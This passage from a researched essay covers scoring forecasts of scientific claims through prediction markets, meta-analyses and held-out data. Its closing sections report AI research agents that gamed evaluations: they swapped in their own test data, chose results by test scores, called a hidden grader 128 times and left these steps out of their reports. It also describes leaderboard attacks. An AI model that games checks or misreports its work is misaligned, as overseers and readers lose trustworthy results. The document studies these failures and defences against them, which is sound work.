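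False identities don't increase the profit from a given price movement. Chen and colleagues point out that under these markets' scoring rules, the total payment depends only on the first price, the last price and the result. Moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 in one trade therefore earns the same as having ten accounts move it 0.01 each. But each new account may bring a free endowment, and its liability is limited, so the owner can abandon it if it loses. Ten accounts that buy the same claim also look like ten people who have studied it.

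A manipulator may prefer to change the outcome rather than the price. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports unusual trading in bitcoin itself at the times when Polymarket settled five-minute contracts. In a replication market, the equivalent would be influencing the replication team. Once the draw has picked a claim, multiplying the payoff by 20 makes the reward for doing this 20 times as large.

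### How long do manipulated prices last?

Older experiments were mostly reassuring about market manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets in which some traders earned extra money if prices were higher. These traders did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders expected inflated offers and allowed for them. In a field experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets before the race. The bets' effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

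But in other laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (*Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, 2013) found that well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to manipulate the market could destroy its ability to inform. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that participants acting as managers relied too little on prices and chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation, even if there was none. Prices may therefore lose much of their value if the organizer can't convince readers that nobody has manipulated them.

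*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest test. It used Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. The researchers selected 817 markets that would each cost no more than about $2 to move. In each market, they chose at random whether to make one trade that raised the price by 5 percentage points, make one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. They then compared the raised markets with the lowered ones.

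| Time after the trade | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect was still there after two months. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, reversing 33% of the change in a week compared with 17% in markets with fewer. They reversed 47% of the change when Metaculus, another forecasting site, had the same question and 23% when it didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets with a currency that people could exchange for dollars. Those prices seemed to recover faster, but the trades still had a visible effect when the data ended after six days.

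The racetrack and Manifold results can both be right. Bettors at a racetrack see similar races every day and probably agree roughly on what the odds should be, so a strange price stands out. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices recover more fully when traders already agree, less when they treat the price as evidence, and not at all when they adopt it entirely as their own belief. A 5-point push is also small enough to look like somebody's honest opinion, while a 40-point push might attract more opposition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one cheap trade can make a hopeless claim look solid, but a lasting shift of a few points could move a claim into or out of the 12 that an organizer has promised to test.

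### Thin markets populated by AI agents

Chen and colleagues' proof applies to AI agents as well as to people, provided that the agents try to maximize their average payment and can't escape their losses. Software trained to maximize average reward may meet the first condition better than people do, because it needn't be averse to risk. The variance still matters, because an agent learns little from a reward that is zero on 95% of claims and very large on the rest. To estimate its average score as precisely as if every claim were tested, it needs at least 20 times as many claims. The number of replications therefore limits how fast it can learn to be accurate, however many forecasts it makes.

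Manipulated prices would probably persist in markets on scientific claims too. Manifold's markets had 27 traders on average, many more than each claim is likely to attract when there are thousands of claims, and most scientific claims have no second site where traders can check the price. Automated traders don't seem to solve the problem, since bots looking for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold.

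The protection that Teschner and colleagues found in a second trader is less likely to carry over to a market for AI agents. It worked because a manipulator couldn't be sure of making the last move. An operator who controls both traders can be sure, and opening another account for an agent costs almost nothing. Holzmeister and colleagues could ask for a PhD. A market for agents would need a similar requirement, such as a deposit for each account or a verified operator who is responsible for the losses of all their agents.

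Copies of the same model could correct a manipulated price or help preserve it. If each copy forms its own view of a claim before looking at the price, the copies will mostly agree and will trade against a manipulator. But an author who has learned what wording impresses that model can mislead all of them at once without making a trade. If the copies look at the price first and defer to it, they will help preserve the manipulator's effect on it. Organizers can test their own market by repeating Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment in it, making small random trades on random claims and recording how much of each price change the agents undo.

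## Do later meta-analyses settle an estimate?

Organizers can pay for only a few replications, but other researchers may study the same effects. A meta-analysis pools those studies into one figure, which organizers can use to score earlier estimates without collecting any data. Pooling reduces random error, but not errors that most of the studies share.

### How pooling works

A meta-analysis usually weights each study by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard error. Suppose three later trials measure the school programme's effect in standard deviations of pupils' scores, which lets researchers combine results from different tests.

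| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Weight if it varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 80 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | 50 |
| Pooled effect | | | 0.15 | 0.18 |

If the programme has the same true effect everywhere, the pooled effect is (100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20) / 600 = 0.15. Its standard error is 1/√600, or about 0.04, which is smaller than any single trial's.

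A random-effects model assumes instead that the true effect differs between trials, because schools and pupils differ. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity and write its variance as τ². Each trial's weight becomes 1/(variance + τ²). The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.10 for the true effects, so τ² is 0.01. Trial B then loses much of its advantage in weight, and the pooled effect rises to 0.18.

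The choice of pooling model can decide who scores better. If Ana had estimated 0.10 and Ben 0.22, Ana would be closer to a pooled estimate of 0.15, but Ben would be closer to one of 0.18. The organizers therefore have to name the model before anyone sees the trials.

Heterogeneity also changes what an estimate is scored against, because a meta-analysis reflects the mix of places that researchers happened to study. Suppose the programme adds 0.30 in rural schools and nothing in city schools, and half of all schools are rural. The average effect is 0.15, but if eight of the ten published trials took place in rural schools, the trials will average about 0.24. Scoring against that figure marks down anyone who correctly answered 0.15 for schools in general or zero for city schools.

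### Pooled effects and large replications

In 2020, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with preregistered, multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pooled effect was significantly larger than the replication effect in 12 of the 15, and on average nearly three times as large. Effects from single studies also shrank when SCORE replicated them, but a meta-analysis is supposed to be more reliable than a single study.

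The pooled effects did contain information about the replication effects. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. The line that best fits the 15 pairs predicts a replication effect of 0.80 times the pooled effect, minus 0.18, or about 0.14 for a pooled effect of 0.40. The meta-analyses are therefore a reasonable guide for organizers who only want to know which of two effects is larger, but they are a poor target for scoring estimates of size. If the true effect were 0.14 and forecasts were scored against a pooled effect of 0.40, a correct forecast would have a squared error of 0.07, worse than the zero error for a forecast of 0.40.

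Lewis and colleagues don't accept that the replications are simply right and the meta-analyses wrong. In the 15 literatures, the average variance of the true effects was 0.11 (a standard deviation of 0.33). With that much variation, a replication can find a small effect without contradicting the literature. In the median literature, about 20% of the true effects were no larger than the replication's average effect.

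Some replications may also have weakened the effect they were testing. One of the 15 findings is that people become more willing to meet members of an outgroup after imagining a conversation with one. In the original study, British non-Muslims imagined meeting British Muslims. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the outgroup, although prejudice against Muslims probably varied across the nine countries involved. The studies in the meta-analysis had used outgroups chosen to suit the local setting. In another case, two of the authors got an effect of 0.17 in their first attempt to replicate a learning experiment, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they corrected some minor departures from the original method, the effect was 0.71.

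The evidence on how much such details matter is mixed. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined 68 effects from projects in which many laboratories followed one protocol, with only minor changes in setting and population, and found little heterogeneity. But if the protocol were badly chosen, all the laboratories would get a small effect, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation that Lewis and colleagues prefer.

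### Publication bias

The best-known reason for distrusting a pooled effect is publication bias: significant results get published more often than others. Suppose the school programme's true effect is 0.10 and 100 teams each run a trial with about 400 pupils, which gives a standard error of 0.10. A trial needs an estimate of about 0.20 to be significant. About 17 trials reach that level by luck, with an average estimate of 0.25, while the other 83 average 0.07. If journals publish all the significant trials and one in five of the rest, the published trials average 0.16, which is 60% too high.

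None of these teams did anything wrong, and running more such trials would only make readers more confident in 0.16. An agent scored against pooled effects will learn to report 0.16, as with the biased test in the first section, so its forecasts will reflect journals' publishing habits as well as the programme's effect.

Pooled estimates can also drift as evidence accumulates. If later teams test 1,600 pupils each, the standard error falls to 0.05, a smaller effect reaches significance, and the published trials average about 0.13 under the same publication habits. A living meta-analysis, which reviewers update whenever a new study appears, would then fall from 0.16 even though the programme had not changed. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this pattern. It found that estimated bias generally fell as the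 number of pooled results rose, though not in the largest meta-analyses in three of its four fields. However, it compared different literatures rather than following any one over time. If drift is usually downward, an agent that can choose its resolution date has an incentive to settle high estimates early.

### Correcting the pooled effect

A selection model estimates how much more likely journals are to publish significant results and corrects for it. In the example, the ratio is five to one. Counting each published non-significant trial five times restores the original 17 and 83, and the average returns to 0.10. The correction is exact because the ratio is known. Usually a statistician has to estimate the ratio from the same published studies, which may be few.

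Another method uses the fact that small studies exaggerate more. It fits a line to the published effects, plotted against their standard errors, and estimates the effect at a standard error of zero, which only an infinitely large study would have. The published trials in the example average 0.16 at a standard error of 0.10 and 0.126 at 0.05, so the line reaches 0.09 at zero. A variant uses the squared standard error and gives 0.11. Statisticians call the two versions PET and PEESE and often use them together. Both give wrong estimates if small studies have larger effects for a real reason, such as more careful teaching in a programme with only a few schools.

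Robust Bayesian meta-analysis runs many models and averages their results, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the full version as 36 models, which combine two assumptions about whether there is an effect, two about heterogeneity, and nine about publication bias (none, six selection models, PET and PEESE). The paper also applies the method to studies of precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. The overwhelming pooled evidence for precognition largely disappears after correcting for publication bias. Organizers who scored claims against the uncorrected meta-analysis would have marked precognition as true.

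Bartoš and colleagues used robust Bayesian averaging on more than 68,000 meta-analyses. The probabilities in the table start from even odds that an effect exists.

| Field | Median probability of an effect, uncorrected | Corrected | Average overestimate of effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.0% | 29.7% | 1.62 times |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% | 70.7% | 1.78 times |
| Psychology | 98.9% | 55.7% | 1.39 times |
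| Economics | 99.9% | 29.7% | 2.16 times |

In economics, 82% of the meta-analyses found a significant effect before correction for publication bias. If we scored a claim as true whenever its pooled effect was significant, we would therefore accept most claims, including many that are more likely false than true under the corrected analysis. Bartoš and colleagues warn that the patterns their method attributes to publication bias can have other causes, including real differences between studies.

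The overestimate for psychology, a factor of 1.39, is much smaller than the factor of nearly three in Kvarven and colleagues' comparison. The two figures cover different effects, but the gap suggests that the corrections miss part of the overestimate. Kvarven and colleagues tried three corrections (a selection model, PET-PEESE and the older trim-and-fill method), and none brought the pooled effects meaningfully closer to the replications.

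Lewis and colleagues tested whether any amount of this bias could explain the gap. They assumed the worst case, in which every significant result in the expected direction was published and almost no other results were, so they pooled only those other results. In the school example this would give 0.07, which is below the truth. In 13 of the psychology literatures it reduced the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 the pooled effect was still larger than the replication effect. The test assumes that journals and authors care only whether a result is significant. If they also prefer larger effects among the non-significant results, the remaining studies are biased too, which makes the test less conservative.

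The corrections also don't agree well with each other. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a selection model corrected the same education literature less than PET-PEESE did. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) is more encouraging. It estimated selection in psychology once from the original studies alone and once with their replications included, and the results were broadly similar, though the original studies alone suggested somewhat milder selection.

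In Li and colleagues' own tests, the accuracy of the correction depended heavily on the assumed ratio. They used meta-analyses to forecast two large replications of infant research, with the lead author blind to the replication effects. One concerned infants' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. A meta-analysis of 34 studies had given an effect of 0.67, while the replication in 67 laboratories gave 0.35. Li and colleagues assumed that significant results were 4.7 times as likely to be published, a figure from other meta-analyses of child development. Correcting for this reduced the share of forecasts that were too high from 89% to 53%, and the average overestimate from 0.36 to 0.06. But a selection model that estimated the ratio from the speech studies raised the pooled effect from 0.69 to 0.92, further from the replication result.

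Even the successful correction may have worked partly by luck. The infants in the replication were on average twice as old as those in the meta-analysis, and 56% of the samples heard a language that was not their own, compared with 8% in the meta-analysis. Some of the gap may therefore be a real difference between populations. Meta-regression, which predicts an effect from features such as age and language, should in principle allow for this, but it raised the average error of the corrected forecasts from 0.28 to 0.49. In the second replication, on whether infants prefer helpful characters, the correction barely reduced the errors, and most of the 95% prediction intervals contained only about 85% of the results.

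A simpler precaution is to give small studies less weight. Random-effects weights tend to give them more, as in the example with trials A, B and C. *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) applied several pooling methods to 172 meta-analyses and found clear signs of selection. The methods that gave the smallest average effects also came closest to the PET-PEESE corrections. An organizer with thousands of claims would probably have to apply one correction to all of them. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) does this with robust Bayesian averaging, on the grounds that tailoring a model to each meta-analysis would be hard to scale and would make the results less comparable. It also cautions that the method detects only the kinds of bias its models describe.

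### Choosing what goes into the pool

Two careful reviewers can pool the same literature and get different answers. Lakens, Hilgard and Staaks (2016), in *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses*, note that flexible inclusion criteria and conflicting conclusions from the same studies have led some people to doubt that meta-analyses can be objective. Five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include unpublished trials or pupils under seven, allow 32 different selections of data. A reviewer with a stake in the result could raise the pooled effect from 0.15 to 0.25 by finding a reason to drop trial B from the earlier table.

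Plain mistakes matter less than an agent's additions, because errors in random directions partly cancel in an average, while the agent's additions would all point the same way. In *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020) tried to recalculate 500 effects from 33 meta-analyses. They could not reproduce 224, mostly because the meta-analysts had not explained how they selected or computed the effects. The recalculated effects changed the overall results of 13 meta-analyses, but only slightly.

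Suppose ten equally weighted studies average 0.10, and an agent has estimated 0.20. The agent then writes five more studies that average 0.40, which raises the pooled effect to (10 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.40) / 15 = 0.20. Against this average, the agent's estimate has no error, while a forecaster who correctly said 0.10 has a squared error of 0.01. Shifting the average this far takes half as many new studies as old ones. In Bartoš and colleagues' data, the median meta-analysis pooled 66 results in economics but only 5 in medicine, where three new studies would be enough.

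The agent needn't invent anything. If the effect really varies, it can run honest trials in the schools where the programme works best. It could also run one large trial instead of five ordinary ones. Under the simple weights, a trial five times as large has the same influence as five trials. A random-effects model limits the influence of a single large trial, because no study can have a weight above 1/τ², but it doesn't stop many smaller trials from moving the average. If τ² stays at 0.01, the large trial would raise the average to only 0.14, while five ordinary ones would still raise it to 0.20.

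### The ivermectin trials

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several meta-analyses concluded that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevented deaths from the disease. Many of them included a large Egyptian trial that reported a fall in deaths of more than 90%. The preprint server withdrew the trial's preprint in July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* describes a spreadsheet from one of the suspect ivermectin trials that contained repeating blocks of data. Once reviewers excluded the apparently fabricated trials, the meta-analyses no longer showed a clear benefit.

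*Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) is the corrected version of one of these meta-analyses. It gives a risk ratio of 0.08 for the potentially fraudulent trial, meaning patients on ivermectin died 92% less often than the others. For the trials with a low risk of bias, the ratio is 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.66, which is consistent with no effect. According to an NEJM blog post (2022), one of the authors offered a retraction as soon as the news broke.

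In another correction, a team reported that its results were largely unaffected when it left out the withdrawn trial, but *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* points out that the team had also added data from three other studies and removed one without saying so. Withdrawing a trial also does not immediately remove it from later work. Cruciani explains in *Correction* that his team submitted a meta-analysis in August 2021 without knowing that the trial had been withdrawn the month before.

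If organizers had resolved estimates of ivermectin's effect in June 2021, they would have rewarded forecasters for predicting a benefit that the better trials did not find.

### Flooding a literature

A research group used to need years to produce five papers. An agent with access to a public dataset can do it much faster, and something like this already seems to be happening in health research. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, a large US survey of health and nutrition, to link one predictor to one health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, companies that sell authorship of mass-produced papers,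 are partly responsible.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers linking it to predictors ranging from vitamin C to overactive bladder. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, only 13 remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction could not include analyses that researchers ran but never published. Many papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 left out available survey years, which would let an author pick the years that gave the best result.

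The problem extends beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) checked 36 health and biomedical data sources and found nine where publications had risen far above their earlier trend. These nine featured in 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend predicted. Some of the excess may be legitimate, but titles also became more formulaic.

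Meta-analysis works badly when many papers analyse the same survey, because the papers share participants but the usual formula treats them as independent. If ten papers all use the same people, the formula makes the pooled effect look more than three times as precise as it is. Any quirk in the survey also appears in all ten.

### Protecting the pool

One defence is to exclude an agent's own studies from the pool, which brings the average in the simple example back from 0.20 to 0.10. But two agents can write studies for each other's claims. Each would then be scored against a pool that includes the other's papers, and the average would be 0.20 again. To prevent this, organizers would need to exclude studies by everyone connected with the agent, which requires knowing who is behind each paper. The rule also scores agents against pools with different amounts of noise, which can rank them wrongly,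 as happened to Ana and Ben in the first section.

Fixing the inclusion rule in advance stops reviewers from choosing studies by their results, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the rule and writing papers to satisfy it. The suspect ivermectin trials called themselves randomized trials, so they would have met a typical rule. Some researchers therefore want reviewers to check whether a trial can be trusted, and INSPECT-SR is a planned tool for doing so. *Flaws in ivermectin data suggest COVID-19 meta-analyses need rethinking* describes a letter in which Kyle Sheldrick and colleagues go further and propose pooling only trials whose individual patient data reviewers can inspect. Inspecting the data would have exposed the repeating blocks in the spreadsheet, but it would not detect more careful fabrication or honest trials run in unusually favourable schools.

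Publishers can also restrict which papers reach the pool. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers stopped considering papers based only on NHANES without further research. This makes it harder to flood the pool, but it also shuts out sound work, and researchers can switch to other journals or datasets.

Counting only preregistered studies deals with more of these problems than the other remedies. If the organizers include every registered study, whatever its result and whether or not a journal published it, then publication bias disappears and the agent can't try many analyses and report the best. This leaves fewer studies to count, and for many claims there would be none. Registration also has to come before the data are available. Otherwise, an agent could analyse a public survey like NHANES in private,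 find a strong result, and then register that analysis as if it had not yet looked at the data.

A properly registered study can still be one of five run in carefully chosen schools. To limit this, the organizers can give each type of school a fixed weight equal to its share of all schools, no matter how many studies are run there. In the rural and city example, eight rural trials and two city trials would then average 0.15 instead of 0.24, and adding more rural trials would not change the average.

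## What can held-out data check, and what can it not?

Held-out data are available as soon as researchers finish collecting their own data, while a meta-analysis can't be done until other people have finished their studies. The researchers set aside part of their data at random, explore the rest however they like, settle on one estimate, and score it once on the part they haven't seen.

Suppose the school trial measures 2,000 pupils on 20 unrelated tests. If the programme does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one test shows a significant difference. Researchers who search the first 1,000 pupils may therefore find a gain in spelling that is due to luck. But they must then check only spelling in the other 1,000, where a false claim has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. That chance stays the same however many analyses they tried earlier and however few they report, because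 none of them used the second half.

Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose a version in which readers don't have to trust the researchers:

1. The researchers assemble and clean the data.
2. An outside custodian splits the data at random, scrambles the identifying numbers and gives the researchers one half.
3. The researchers analyse that half, present the results and revise their methods.
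4. They submit the paper to a journal, and referees ask for more changes.
5. Once the editor has accepted the methods, the custodian releases the other half. The researchers run the agreed analysis on it and publish whatever comes out.

The editor decides before anyone knows the final result, so the journal can't reject the paper for finding no effect. This would remove one of the main causes of publication bias.

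### Faults that both halves share

The two halves of a randomly split dataset differ only by chance, so they share the same faults. If ambitious head teachers chose the programme, if the test resembles the programme's exercises, or if every school is rural, estimates from both halves will be misleading in the same way. Fafchamps and Labonne acknowledge that their method still gives biased estimates if the data are unreliable or the code is faulty.

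*LeakBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that build medical prediction models, contains two examples of misleading scores. On the main task, all its reference models had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. But when one hospital was left out of the training data, two of them did no better than guessing for patients whom the training data did not cover well, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.49. Other models used information that would not yet exist when a doctor needed the prediction. They scored about 0.45 on a measure where sound models scored 0.25 to 0.33, entirely because of this leak. A random split can't reveal such a leak if the held-out patients' records contain the same later entries. The developers built the leaky models on purpose, so the figures show how large the error can be but not how often agents make it.

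The two halves can also be too closely related. *BAITBENCH* (2026) includes a task in which every public test case has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. A program that looks up the nearest copy does well on the public test but gains nothing on fresh cases. In the school trial, classmates share a teacher, so the custodian should keep each school entirely in one half.

### What the split costs

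A trial with 800 pupils has an 81% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With half the pupils, the chance falls to 52%. Researchers who already know what they want to test should therefore register the analysis in advance and use all the data.

The split is more useful when they don't know where to look. Fafchamps and Labonne imagine a treatment that affects only one of 100 possible outcomes. A researcher with a registered plan tests ten outcomes on the full sample, which may not include the right one. A researcher with a split sample tries all 100 on the first half and retests only the significant ones, usually about six, on the second. Both correct for the number of tests. Their formulas give these chances of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

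| Sample size | Plan certain to include the right outcome | Plan with a 50% chance of including it | Split sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 32% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 48% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 87% |

The split sample never beats a plan that is certain to include the right outcome, but in large samples it easily beats a plan that might miss that outcome. If the custodian has to keep groups of 20 together, and people within a group are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), reaching 80% takes about 5,000 people. Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting small, expensive trials.

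Researchers can also combine the two methods by registering the hypotheses they care about most, testing those on the full sample, and using the split to look for others. The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder proposed such a hybrid for field experiments in 2017.

### The best of a hundred worthless estimates

All this assumes the researchers look at the second half only once. With 1,000 held-out cases and an outcome with variance 1, the standard error of a mean is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. If an agent tests 100 unrelated effects that are all zero, the largest result will on average be 2.5 standard errors above zero, or about 0.08. A reader who saw only that result would calculate a p-value of about 0.01.

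Organizers who know about all 100 tests can correct for them by requiring a result of about 0.11. The problem also grows slowly with the number of tests, since the best of 10,000 worthless estimates would show a result of only 0.12. But these figures assume that the agent wrote its list before seeing any results. The problem can be much worse when queries are adaptive, meaning that each one can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

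*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine-learning competitions. Suppose the held-out data are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the site reports the accuracy of every submission. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. The kept sets are on average slightly better than chance on these labels, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one.

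| Random submissions | Accuracy of the best single one | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The attacker has learned nothing about the subject, and on new cases every one of these submissions would be right half the time.

Honest analysts can make a milder version of this mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a coin-flip label. An imaginary analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a rule. The rule was more than 63% accurate on both sets but 50% accurate on fresh data. The analyst had used the held-out data only to double-check each variable, which looks like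 good practice.

### A reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst has the training data and sends in queries that ask for an average, such as the accuracy of a prediction rule. The organizers set a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget. For each query, the program does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
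2. Otherwise, it calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already calculate.
5. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus some random noise, takes one off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

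With a threshold of 0.04, an analyst whose rule is 63% accurate on the training data and 62% accurate on the held-out data gets the answer 63%. If the rule is only 50% accurate on the held-out data, the answer might be 50.7%. The analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out cases from the first answer, and the noise in the second hides the influence of any single case. In the simulation, this method prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good rule.

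The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks allowed grows more slowly than the square of that size.

But the constants in the proof are very large. Under the paper's formula, answering 100 queries to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a limit of ten failures, takes about 14 million held-out cases. Using a fresh set of cases for each query would take about 42,000 in total. Thresholdout's guarantee requires fewer cases than fresh sets only after about 30,000 queries, which is a lot for a person but not for software. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used looser settings and worked with 10,000 cases, but the guarantee did not apply.

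Thresholdout also can't confirm small effects, because its answers may be wrong by as much as the threshold. An agent that keeps submitting overfitted rules, by accident or on purpose, will use up the budget, including for any other agents that share the holdout.

### The Ladder

Competitions need less information than Thresholdout provides, because a leaderboard only has to show each team's best score. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If a team's best error rate is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01, a submission with an error rate of 0.295 gets the reply "0.30", while one with 0.281 gets "0.28", rounded to the margin. An attacker who submits random answers therefore can't tell which sets were slightly lucky, and has little to combine in a vote. A second version calculates the margin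 from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

If a site reports every score, the worst-case error of its leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions make the error ten times as large. Under the Ladder, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises the main term of the error bound by only about a quarter. This bound assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of held-out cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also suits contests on a single question better than thousands of separate claims that each need their own score.

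Human competitors don't seem to have overfitted much to the public scores in the one contest that Blum and Hardt examined, a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. In total, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Public scores came from 3,600 photographs and the final ranking from another 8,400. The top 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the public photographs than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was within the range of chance. Replacing Kaggle's method with the Ladder would hardly have changed the ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. The teams also averaged only nine submissions each.

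Results from re-collected test sets are less reassuring. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites GSM1k, a careful re-creation of an existing benchmark, on which language models' accuracy was up to 8% lower than on the original. This may be because the original questions had got into the models' training data, rather than because developers had tuned their models to the score.

### What AI research agents do with test data

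In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole research projects. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that neither system's models could have seen in training.

To test whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of those answers at random. A method without access to the answers could then score not much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Across 20 runs each, neither system looked at the answers. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, because it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, with less effect on its scores. Securing the test file doesn't prevent this if a system can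 choose different test data. The systems' finished papers often didn't mention the change.

The agents' choice of data was poor in other ways. Luo and colleagues offered the agents 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, it made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever they were. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports similar problems in two case studies, where agents relied entirely on small synthetic datasets or hand-picked examples.

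Luo and colleagues found no clear sign that the systems picked flattering metrics. The researchers supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that made one of them look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than these two measures in 16 of 40 runs. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but a reader still can't assume the reported metric is the one the organizers asked for.

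The systems' clearest fault was how they chose which experiment to report. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments and ranked them by their results on the training data and on a validation set, the data meant for choosing between methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. Each condition had 200 trials.

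| System and choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picks the top-ranked candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory picks the bottom-ranked candidate | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the top-ranked candidate | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 picks the bottom-ranked candidate | 0% | 49% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times. The bottom-ranked candidate wasn't necessarily a foolish choice, because it can be reasonable to distrust a method that does well in validation and badly on the test. But once a system has used the test scores to choose a result, they are no longer an independent check on it. The developers caused this problem by letting the part of the system that picks results see the test scores.

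More recent agents do similar things. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show they knew about it. When Owen removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent built on the model GLM-5.2 wrote a program that called the hidden-test grader 128 times and kept the settings that scored best. An automated judge still marked the result as valid. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

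Selection of this kind is hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor projects that did or did not contain one of the four faults, some of which they had inserted by hand. The auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the code and the logs of every run. With the code and logs, it caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a fault, more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false, so a person would have to check them. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that research tools should automatically log everything an agent does, rather than rely on a description written afterwards.

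### Keeping the second half secret

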